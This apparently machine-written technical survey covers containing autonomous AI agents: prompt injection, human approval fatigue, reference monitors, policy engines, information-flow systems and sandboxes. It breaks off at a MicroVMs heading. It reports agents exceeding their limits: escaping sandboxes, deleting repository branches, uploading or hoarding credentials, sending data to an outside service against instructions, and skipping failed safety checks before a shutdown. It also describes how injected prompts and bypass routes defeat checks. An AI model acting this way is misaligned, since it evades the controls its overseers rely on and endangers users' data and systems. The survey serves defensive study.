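# Containing autonomous AI agents: sandboxing and policy enforcement in cooperative software

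## What an agent can do and what has to be contained

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and reading the results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Agents write and run software, edit files and send email, and some trade stocks. Containing an agent means restricting what it can reach and change, to limit the harm that a mistake or an attack can do. Where these restrictions can be placed, and how reliable they are, depends on how the parts of the agent fit together.

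### From a request to an effect

A language model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the loop, offers the model a set of tools and carries out the model's tool calls.

Pirch and colleagues use the example of a user who asks such a system to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's message, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (here a weather service and a spreadsheet program) and any stored notes relevant to the task, such as where the user lives. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns text. If the text contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the harness parses the call and runs the operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness then adds the result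 to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this cycle until the model produces a final message for the user instead of another call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Running a tool usually means starting a process, which is a program in execution with its own share of memory. A process can do little more than arithmetic by itself. To open a file or contact another machine, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) explains that this holds for every interaction a program has with its surroundings, legitimate or not. Saving the spreadsheet only requires the kernel to write the file to disk. The weather request also has to reach a company's server,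 which answers only if the request carries a credential, a secret such as a key, token or password that lets its holder act with some authority. The server can check the credential, but it generally cannot determine whether a person, a harness or a stray script sent the request.

Many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. The developers know in advance what code the weather tool will run, but not what a shell will run, because the model supplies it. The harness handles only the line of text that starts a program, and the program can then make thousands of system calls that never pass through the harness.

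A designer could put a limit at any of six points along this path, and each kind of limit depends on something different.

| Point on the path | A limit that could go there | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Screen web pages, files and tool results before the model reads them | The screen recognising hostile text |
| The model | Train and instruct it to avoid harmful calls | The model's tendencies, which vary from run to run |
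| The tool call, before the harness carries it out | Let a rule, a second model or a person allow or refuse it | The action arriving as a tool call, and a correct judgement |
| The process | Have the kernel refuse it certain files or connections | The kernel and its settings |
| The edge of the environment | Restrict egress, the traffic that leaves it | All traffic taking the guarded route |
| The outside service | Issue a credential with narrow powers, such as read-only access | The service enforcing those powers |

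A limit applies only to the actions that pass through it. Codex, for instance, runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment with rules on what may enter, leave and persist. Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools that the user adds from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. Similarly, settings on the user's laptop do not apply to tools that run elsewhere, such as Anthropic's web search, which runs on Anthropic's servers when Claude calls it.

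### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates three ways an agent can do damage. The first is misuse by the user, which can be malicious or careless, as when someone tells an agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. The second is misbehaviour by the model, a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on Anthropic's incident log, which also records an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes the logged cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model was working on the user's problem and went beyond what the user had authorised.

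Outside attackers are the remaining source. Besides ordinary hacking, they can use prompt injection, which means planting text to redirect a model. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) calls the injection direct when the attacker writes into the prompt, and indirect when the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read while working, such as a web page.

In practice the three overlap. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but it led the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker had written the instruction, the user gave it to the model, and the model followed it. Anthropic's model-level defences treated the user's typed instructions as evidence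 of what the user wanted, so they had nothing unusual to detect.

A hard boundary does not rely on that assumption. If the agent's code cannot read the credentials, or the environment blocks traffic to unknown addresses, the secret does not leak, and nobody has to work out anyone's intent beforehand. This is the main advantage of a hard boundary, but within its limits it allows deletions the user will regret as well as those the user wanted. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks an agent's inputs and outputs from the host machine, and it faces the same difficulty. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where an instruction came from and what the user intended. A monitor can only approximate the instruction's origin, and nobody can fully specify the user's intent in advance, so a monitor that only allows or refuses actions will either block some legitimate work or let some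 attacks through.

### Blast radius and human approval

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and "how much damage one could do". The second is the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access. If *p* is the probability of a failure over some period and *B* is the blast radius, the expected damage from that failure is at most *p* × *B*. If *p* halves while *B* triples, this upper limit rises by 50%. The worst case is still *B* unless *p* is zero.

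By Anthropic's account, training and safeguards have lowered *p*, while *B* has grown. On a prompt injection benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, though the figure rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test by the firm Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against newer Claude models with an automatic reviewer switched on. But the testers had tuned those attacks against Opus 4.7, so the result does not measure an attacker who adapts to the newer models. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected a year before it described its containment designs. The company also counts the model's skill toward *B*, since a more capable model can do more with the same permissions.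 It judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for a release in April 2026.

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each risky action. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed permission to write, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's records showed that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the share at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't checking them. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they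 weren't working on their own projects, but that would not explain the decline. This is approval fatigue, in which people give each prompt less attention as they see more of them. Users do seem to read when there is something worth reading, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Even an attentive reviewer may have too little information to judge what an agent is about to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves a short command that runs a script also approves everything in the script. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues more generally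 that approval "protects only the effects it is asked about".

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to a second model, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. That was far more than the testers blocked, but about one in nine still got through. Better reviewing, by people or models, lowers *p* but does not change *B*, because an action the reviewer misses still has all the agent's access.

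### Confinement and the reference monitor

Half a century ago, computer scientists were already working on both parts of this problem, the untrusted program and the check that restricts it.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. Even if the customer has prevented all unauthorised access, the service can still leak that data to the program's owner, and the customer will probably never find out. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution for "an arbitrary program". The program might well stop working under confinement, but it must not be able to leak data.

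One sufficient rule is total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since programs need the supervisor (roughly, the kernel) for nearly everything. His weaker rule lets a confined program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. The problem is then in the trusted supervisor, where data can escape through three kinds of channel. The first is storage that one program writes and another reads. The second is legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, in which a few bits of private data could be hidden. The third is covert channels, which were never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's load, which another program can measure. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

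The code that an agent's model writes or fetches corresponds roughly to Lampson's service. Lampson was concerned with leaks, but an agent can also delete files or spend money, so containment has to restrict its actions as well as prevent leaks.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, dealt with access more broadly. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared a malicious user who was entitled to be on the machine and could write programs for it. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what is authorised. The mechanism that does this has to meet three conditions:

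1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus itself, and must then be as tamper-proof and as open to testing as the check is.
3. It must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

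The second condition leads to what security engineers now call the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Anderson showed how fast it can grow. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system, GCOS III, was running, often on the user's behalf. So the check was not always invoked. GCOS III did not qualify as the reference monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was much too large to test completely, and a number of successful penetration exercises had shown that it did not protect itself well.

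Many current agents do no better at meeting these conditions. A prompt instruction that forbids an action fails because later text can lead the model to disregard it. A second model that reviews tool calls may come closer to meeting the first two conditions, but no one can test a large neural network completely. Pirch and colleagues studied four open-source agents similar to OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose assistant, and found that all four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted input. *Kairos* moves its monitor to the host and claims that the monitor meets Anderson's three conditions, but it assumes two of them, resistance to tampering and small size.

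The second condition also divides containment methods into two families. Some rely on cooperative software, such as a policy engine that checks each tool call, and work only while the agent's code sends its actions through that software. Others use an outside boundary, such as a virtual machine, which limits the agent no matter what code it runs, as long as the boundary is sound.

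## Policy enforcement inside cooperative software

A policy engine checks each action an agent proposes against written rules and tells the harness whether to carry it out. Microsoft released one in April 2026 as part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of packages that developers can add to existing agents. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* compares current agents to untrusted programs that share a computer with few controls on what each one does, and gives the toolkit roughly the role of the kernel. Microsoft has also published test results for the toolkit and a long list of its weaknesses. The developers of another Microsoft agent have described what went wrong when they ran it in production.

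### One check, step by step

The check begins when the model's text contains a tool call. Most agent frameworks let developers attach extra code at certain points, and the toolkit uses this to intercept the call after the harness has parsed it and before the tool runs. The engine receives the tool's name and arguments, and any information the harness passes on about the user and the session. It looks for a matching rule, returns a verdict and writes a log entry.

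Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit* (2026), a copy of the project's introduction, includes a short policy file. The file allows every action by default, but one rule denies any "drop", "delete" or "truncate" action, all of which destroy data in a database. Another rule holds every outgoing email until the security team approves it. The developer wraps a tool in two lines of code so that each call goes to the engine first. A call to read the table of users then returns its 42 rows, but a call to drop the table never reaches the database, and the harness gets an error that names the rule.

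The engine applies such a rule literally. An update that overwrites every row with blanks is not one of the three operation types in the rule, so the engine would allow it under this file's default. The rule's description reads "Destructive operations require human approval", but the rule blocks those three types outright, with no step for human approval.

In June, Microsoft (2026) added the Agent Control Specification, a common format for stating where these checks happen and what information they use. It defines eight points in an agent's run: startup, the user's input, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, the final output, and shutdown. At each point, the harness sends a snapshot that can include the user's role, earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. Classifiers or a second model can add evidence. The policy engine then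 returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate.

Microsoft's worked example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. Just before the email tool runs, the policy checks the recipient's address and denies the call if the address is external. Programs in two languages load the same policy file and get the same verdict. The specification requires the system to refuse the action ("fail closed") if the policy or the evidence is broken. The harness must still apply the verdict, and a harness that ignored a "deny" would send the email.

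### The case for checking tool calls

When an agent sends an email, the kernel handles only a process writing encrypted bytes to a network connection. The user, file and recipient can be identified at the level of the tool call. Many of the limits an organisation cares about only make sense at that level, because the kernel does not represent things like user records or approvals. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, by a Microsoft employee writing as mosiddi (2026), gives an example in which an agent may make at most 100 calls a minute and needs two people's approval, within 30 minutes, before it deletes a user's record.

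Ordinary access control has a similar limitation. Microsoft points out that a credential for the messaging service Slack may be harmless while an agent posts meeting summaries, but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Slack's server can't distinguish the two cases because the credential is the same in both. A policy engine can, if the harness has recorded what the agent read.

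Rule evaluation is also deterministic, so the same input always produces the same verdict, whereas a model may follow an instruction on one run and disregard it on the next. Developers can therefore test a rule before they rely on it. This determinism applies only to the rules, not to their inputs. The toolkit also includes a classifier that estimates an action's intent, and the specification accepts a second model's opinion as evidence. A rule applied to a mistaken estimate will give the wrong verdict each time it receives that estimate.

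Speed is the other advantage. Microsoft reports that a check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, so the harness can check every call, even after a hundred in an hour, by which point a human reviewer has stopped reading carefully. That figure covers only rule evaluation. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* treats it as the entire delay for a single agent running in one process, but gives a delay of 5 to 50 milliseconds for each interaction between agents on a network, mostly for cryptography and transmission. Even that is short compared with the time a model usually takes to respond.

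### What Microsoft's test measured

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* supports its case for the toolkit with results from an internal test. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.) With safety instructions in the prompt but no enforcement, 26.67% of the prohibited requests went through, compared with none when there was enforcement.

The test in Microsoft's *Benchmark* used 60 prompts, of which 15 asked for something plainly destructive, 15 tried to override the agent's instructions, 15 invented an authority or an emergency, and 15 were legitimate. The system that relied on a prompt let through 12 of the 45 prohibited requests (26.67%). Neither system blocked a legitimate request.

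The first system wasn't a language model. Microsoft writes that the system "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt", names no model, and reports an average response time of 0.02 milliseconds, thousands of times too fast for a real one. So the 26.67% is how often a simulation refused, and it is poor evidence about any actual model.

The 0% result is sounder, but it shows only that the engine applies its rules. Those rules allowed read-only database queries and file reads from one directory, and nothing else. The prohibited prompts all asked for other things, so any correct implementation of the rules would score 0%. The test did not include a harmful sequence of permitted calls, or an agent whose code could reach the database without going through the engine.

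Both figures predate the toolkit's release and also appear in *Agent Control Plane*, an earlier package by the toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique. The copy of the introduction on Gitpedia replaces them with published attacks on real models, including one set that succeeded every time against GPT-4o and Claude 3. Those models are old now, but the attacks support the same conclusion much better than the simulation does.

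### The limits that Microsoft lists

Microsoft describes the toolkit as middleware, software that sits between an application and the services it uses. The toolkit's engine runs in the same process as the agent and provides no operating-system isolation. Microsoft recommends adding network restrictions and running each agent in a separate container, a restricted environment enforced by the kernel.

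Configuration is another weak point. The engine refuses an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating a rule, but it allows every action if no rules have been loaded. In Microsoft's example, a developer installs the toolkit but forgets the policy files, and the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" even though no rule applies to it. A strict mode instead refuses any action the rules don't explicitly permit. Mismatched identifiers could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The toolkit uses two kinds of agent identifier, depending on the programming language, and a rule written for one kind doesn't match agents that carry the other.

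The engine also judges each call separately. If the rules permit an agent to read the customer database and to post on Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel, because both calls pass. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, observed a similar leak with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asked the agent to create a new project with a configuration file copied from an old one, and then to publish the project. Each request was ordinary, but together they leaked a private key contained in the file. Microsoft currently mitigates this problem with filters for patterns such as personal data and a cap on the number of calls, and it is working on rules that cover whole sequences of calls.

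The toolkit also neither tracks which credentials an agent holds nor revokes them between tasks. An agent that receives an email credential for one task may still hold it during the next, which doesn't involve email. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task then gets access to email too.

Finally, the log records what the agent attempted and what the engine decided, without verifying the result. If a web service reports success but returns out-of-date data, the log shows a successful action. An engine that receives only a tool's name and arguments can also be wrong about what the tool does. Adam and colleagues illustrate this with a file-writing tool that also sends the file's size to a metrics service, although the tool's description doesn't mention this. A rule that allows the tool to write the file also allows it to send the size.

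### Four incidents without an attacker

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates faults in cloud services and can repair them. After the agent had been in production for a year, Microsoft described four incidents, none involving an attacker, that had led it to redesign the system.

The first happened in an early test, when the agent's short-lived credential for the code-hosting service GitHub expired. Only the harness was supposed to obtain credentials and decide what they allowed, but nothing enforced this. The agent read the harness's source code and worked out how to start its own login. It asked a researcher to complete the login, then stored the new credentials for later use. Microsoft argues that better checks in the same process would not have helped, since an agent that can read the checking code can also change it, stop it or find a way around it.

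In the second case, a user asked the agent to interpret a screenshot. The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The screenshot was test data, but the agent could have done the same with a customer's. The prompt forbade sending data out this way, but the network allowed it, so the only limit was an instruction the model could fail to follow.

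The third incident began with a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. The agent found it, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The secret was now in two more places where the people who replace old credentials would not know to look. A check on each tool call would probably have found nothing wrong, because reading the repository and saving notes were both part of the job. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

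The fourth did the most direct damage. The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and instead of stopping, the agent recalled an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe and shut the machine down. It had the authority to do this, and the approval policy did not cover the route it used. The safety checks also failed open, because the agent treated missing evidence as good enough.

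Agents also make such mistakes in tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether three agents would leak data in 12 realistic tasks with no adversary. None of the three was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks.

Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. Code that the model writes now runs in its own virtual machine, apart from the policy code, and can use credentials without holding them. Inside the product, the agent can read freely, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft wants to replace approval of every change with an independent reviewer that weighs the operation, its target and the evidence behind it, but calls this the least settled part of the design. Microsoft later found and closed two gaps that the redesign had missed. An action blocked in one tool was still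 available through another channel without the check, and an outside tool server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had accepted the server.

### Inside the agent's process or on the only path

Anderson requires a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to test completely. The GitHub incident violated the first condition, and the shutdown violated the second. Whether a policy engine can meet these conditions depends mostly on where it runs.

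| Where the engine runs | Could the agent's code alter it? | Could an action avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | Yes, if the agent can run code there | Yes, by any route other than a checked tool call |
| In a separate process that the harness consults | Only by breaking the separation | Yes, if the harness doesn't ask or ignores the answer |
| In a separate process on the only path to the effect | Only by breaking the separation | Only if another path opens |

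The strength of an engine in the agent's own process depends on which tools the agent has. If an agent has five fixed tools, and none of them runs code that the model supplies, the model can only produce text and has no direct means of interfering with the engine. The engine then depends on the harness and the tools being correct. If the agent has a shell, the engine checks only the command that starts a program, and the program itself may be able to alter the engine's files or memory.

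One of the toolkit's deployment options puts the engine in a second container beside the agent's. This protects the engine from tampering but does not force the agent's actions to go through it. If the agent's container has its own internet connection, a program running there can use that connection to bypass the engine. To get the guarantee in the table's last row, a developer has to close the other routes with operating system or network tools.

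Waldrep (2026), in *Webhook vs Egress*, makes the same distinction between services that an agent platform consults before it acts and proxies that all network traffic has to cross. He develops a proxy of this kind, so he has an interest in the comparison, but he asks a good question about what happens during an outage. When a policy service doesn't answer in time, some platforms go ahead with the action to keep the agent responsive. If a proxy is on the only route out, an outage normally stops the traffic. Waldrep concedes that a proxy misses anything that doesn't cross the network boundary, such as the actions of an agent that works entirely inside a company's sales software. Moving a check outward from the harness to a proxy also makes it harder to avoid but usually leaves it with less information about the user and the task.

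A rule engine compares most favourably with a model that reviews actions when judged on the third condition, size. Evaluating a list of rules takes little code, and the engine's behaviour doesn't vary. According to the project's introduction, it has 992 conformance tests, and its developers also use fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to find faults. But when the engine shares a process with the agent, the trusted computing base also includes the agent framework, the language runtime and every library in that process. Nobody has tested all of that completely. An engine in its own process has a smaller base, which includes only the engine and whatever stops the agent from bypassing it.

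### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor has limits, and Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what they are. He considered a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it before a step that would break the policy. The monitor knows the steps so far and cannot know what comes next. Schneider showed that every policy such a monitor can enforce has three features:

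1. It judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. A run that breaks the policy does so at some definite point.
3. Nothing that happens after that point can put it right.

Policies with these features are called safety properties. In symbols, let *P*(*σ*) mean that the run *σ* is acceptable, and let *σ*[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. Then ¬*P*(*σ*) implies there is some *i* such that ¬*P*(*σ*[..*i*]*τ*) for every possible continuation *τ*. A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and it must also be able to observe the relevant steps and stop them.

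"Post nothing on Slack after reading the customer database" is a safety property. To enforce it, a monitor needs only one bit of memory to record whether the agent has read the database. The toolkit's failure to catch harmful sequences therefore comes from its design, and Schneider's result doesn't rule out a fix. The toolkit's engine keeps no memory between requests, which makes it easy to run many copies at once. Under the Agent Control Specification, the harness can send the history with each request so that rules can refer to it, but this works only if the harness has recorded the history correctly.

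A monitor can never detect a violation of the policy "the agent must eventually restore the service", because the agent could still restore it later. Adding a deadline makes a violation detectable, but stopping the agent still won't restore the service.

Secrecy is harder to enforce because whether a message reveals something about a confidential document depends on whether the message would have been different if the document had been different. Checking this requires comparing two runs, and a monitor observes only one. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy, such as blocking all outgoing messages after the agent has opened the document, but this also blocks messages unrelated to the document.

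### Checking the program and the data

Several research systems try to make the stricter rule more selective, either by tracking individual pieces of data or by checking a whole program before it starts. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. The first reads the user's request but never the untrusted data, and writes a program of tool calls. The second extracts information from untrusted material such as emails and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each call. Hostile text in an email cannot add a step to the program, though it may produce a false value.

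Progent, by Shi and colleagues (2025), is closer to an ordinary policy engine. It provides a small language for writing rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A model can draft rules to suit each request, which saves work but makes the protection depend on how well the model writes them.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the checks built into a programming language. When the program needs the agent to do something, it specifies the type of result required, such as a list of whole numbers. The model writes code to produce that result, and the compiler checks all of the code before any of it runs. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text instead of the required number. The compiler rejects the code, so the subtraction never happens, and the error message goes back to the model for another try. A system that found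 the error only while running the code would already have changed the balance.

A further, optional check limits what the code may do. To read a file or open a network connection, the code must hold a capability, a value that stands for permission to do so, and it can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program. A sealed container holds secret data. Code may transform the contents, but only with functions that hold no capabilities, so they can't print the data or send it anywhere. For example, the main model, which runs on a company's servers, can plan the analysis of a confidential contract without seeing the text, while a trusted model on the user's own machine reads it.

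Zhao and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with attacks planted in the results of tool calls. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded. According to CaMeL's own paper, none of the 949 succeeded against it with the same model. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one attack succeeded against each system. The comparison includes no undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks the models would have resisted without either system. Zhao and colleagues explain that an attacker can still misuse a capability the task legitimately grants, and that a developer who grants too many capabilities makes the agent vulnerable again.

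These systems can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, though the effect depends on the model and the task. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks and LACUNA about 64%. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81% of the workspace tasks and LACUNA 56%. On a separate benchmark of customer-service conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76% of tasks through LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but a 14-percentage-point gap is substantial.

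LACUNA still depends on the compiler, the runtime and the program around the agent being trustworthy. Two features of the language let code act without holding any capability, and Zhao and colleagues recommend a compiler setting that forbids both. Without that setting, they say, the model's code needs the same treatment as any other untrusted code.

Adam and colleagues check the tools themselves, which the other systems largely assume behave as described. Their method analyses a tool's code to find every effect it could have, such as writing a file or contacting a server. The analysis can't determine in advance which file a tool will write, so the tool's developer also puts small sandboxes around the individual operations, and the analysis verifies that none is missing. A policy engine on the user's side then allows each tool call, refuses it or restricts the sandboxes for that call only.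 If the tool runs on a remote server, the user also needs proof that the server is running the analysed code.

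## Isolation that holds arbitrary code

Isolation works from outside a program to separate it from its surroundings, and the separation is meant to hold whatever the program does. Unlike rules, labels and compiler checks, isolation does not require anyone to know anything about the program or its actions in advance.

### The exact claim

Let *E* be the list of effects that code in a sandbox may have outside it, such as changing the files in one folder or connecting to two named servers. The isolation claim is that for every program *p*,

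Effects(*p*) ⊆ *E*,

provided that the trusted computing base is sound. "Every program" includes the ones the model writes, the ones it downloads, and any that an attacker has written in order to escape. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, describes a sandbox he built for coding agents, and he treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside. It doesn't matter to him whether an injected prompt or the model's own mistake turned it hostile. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, makes the same assumption for agents that manage clusters of servers.

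Judging commands one at a time requires predicting what each command will do. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a sandbox that can inspect a command's arguments, but they warn developers not to rely on this for containment. A rule that matches a tool's name fails if the code renames the tool or contains its own version of it. A sandbox without a network connection doesn't require this prediction, because code inside it can't connect to anything, whatever the code is called.

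The two approaches also fail differently. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of dangerous attempts in testing. If its errors were independent, an agent that made ten such attempts would get at least one through about 69% of the time. A sound boundary blocks every attempt, however many the agent makes. But if the boundary has a flaw, code that exploits it may work every time until someone repairs it. A low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a sandbox is sound, because ordinary programs don't look for flaws.

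The claim also permits everything in *E*, so an agent that may write to a project folder may also wipe it. Most designs leave some kinds of effect out of the claim. Wang and Zheng exclude side channels, such as the timing of a computation, through which a program can leak information without sending a message. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products but excludes leaks through the processor's internal behaviour. Lampson described such covert channels half a century ago, and isolation claims still mostly concern files, connections and processes.

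### What the sandbox shares with the host

The main mechanisms differ in how much of the host machine the agent's code can access directly. The start-up times in this table are rough figures from Wang and Zheng.

| Mechanism | Shared with the host | What enforces the limit | What must be sound | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp) | The kernel and installed programs | The host kernel | The host kernel and the sandbox's settings | About 6 ms to start with Sandlock, which uses Landlock and seccomp, and about 30 ms with bubblewrap; each tool needs suitable permissions |
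| Container (Docker) | The kernel | The host kernel | The host kernel and the program that sets up containers | About 300 ms to start; someone must maintain an image |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A reduced set of kernel functions | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute kernel and the host functions it uses | About 200 ms to start; slower system calls; some programs don't run |
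| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata) | The hardware and a few kernel functions | The processor and a virtual machine monitor | The processor, the monitor and part of the host kernel | About 100 ms to start; memory for another kernel; awkward file and network sharing |
| WebAssembly | The process that runs it | A language runtime | The runtime and every function it offers to the code | Programs need compiling for it; no ordinary shell |

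Wang and Zheng measured only their own sandbox and Docker, so the start-up times for bubblewrap, gVisor and Firecracker are less reliable. Start-up time also depends on how much software has to load.

#### Process sandboxes

In a process sandbox, the agent's code runs directly on the host, and the host kernel refuses some of its system calls. Claude Code uses the built-in Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. By default, commands can change files only in the current folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). According to Anthropic's documentation, any program that a command starts inherits the same limits. This closes the gap that NVIDIA identified in checks on tool calls.

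Linux has two further mechanisms that a program can use without administrator rights. Landlock restricts access to files and network ports, and seccomp filters system calls by type. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes a sandbox built on Landlock whose limits, once applied, last as long as the process does.

Wang and Zheng's system, Sandlock, combines kernel rules with a separate supervisor. The kernel enforces all the rules that can be settled in advance, such as which folders are readable. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on details, such as the address a program wants to contact. Because the program could switch to another address during the check, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it can't rule out such a switch, it refuses the operation.

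Sandlock adds little delay. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, a trivial command took about 5 ms longer with Sandlock than without it, and about 44 times as long with Docker as with Sandlock. A Redis database ran at its normal speed. Passing messages through the supervisor added about 35 microseconds per round trip, far less time than a call to a language model takes. Python, make and other common tools ran unmodified once they had permission to use their temporary folders. Sandlock also passed all ten of its developers' tests of whether it allowed and refused the right actions, but those tests didn't measure how well it resists an attack.

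The kernel is the weak point. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 2026, compared with 11 in the five isolation engines they studied. A sandbox exposes only some of the kernel's flaws, and seccomp can reduce the number further, but one serious flaw may be enough for code to escape. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their security claim, and they recommend a microVM instead for hostile code from many customers.

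#### Containers

A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of the network and of other processes. Unlike a virtual machine, it uses the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the kernel version inside Daytona, a container-based product, matched the host's exactly. A kernel flaw that affects one container therefore affects every container on the machine, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. The software that sets up containers has flaws too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classed 13 of the 16 published vulnerabilities in runc, the program Docker uses for this, as container escapes.

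So a container isn't necessarily a stronger boundary than a process sandbox. Prasakis declines to rank Seatbelt against other mechanisms before establishing what kind of attacker the sandbox faces. A container does help with packaging, since the same image supplies the same tools on every machine.

Containers also use less memory than virtual machines, because they don't need a second kernel, and *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) finds that they often compute at close to normal speed. Networking can slow them down. In Wang and Zheng's test, Redis in Docker reached about 76% of its normal throughput. On a Mac, Docker has to start a Linux virtual machine first, because these containers need a Linux kernel. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) finds that containers took 2.69 times as long to start with Docker Desktop as on native Linux. The virtual machine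 adds to the delay, but it also puts a barrier between the container and macOS.

#### User-space kernels

Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel, called the Sentry, between the agent's code and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry's filter let it make 84 kinds of system call to the host kernel, while the container product they compared it with exposed more than 400. They also found three published gVisor vulnerabilities from the previous two years, none of which allowed code to escape the sandbox.

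Imitating a kernel is difficult, though. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor lacks some system calls, so it runs fewer programs than Docker. The paper also rates gVisor's isolation below full virtualisation because gVisor still passes certain calls to the host. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that memory operations are slower too, because gVisor has to translate each memory address twice.

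#### MicroVMs

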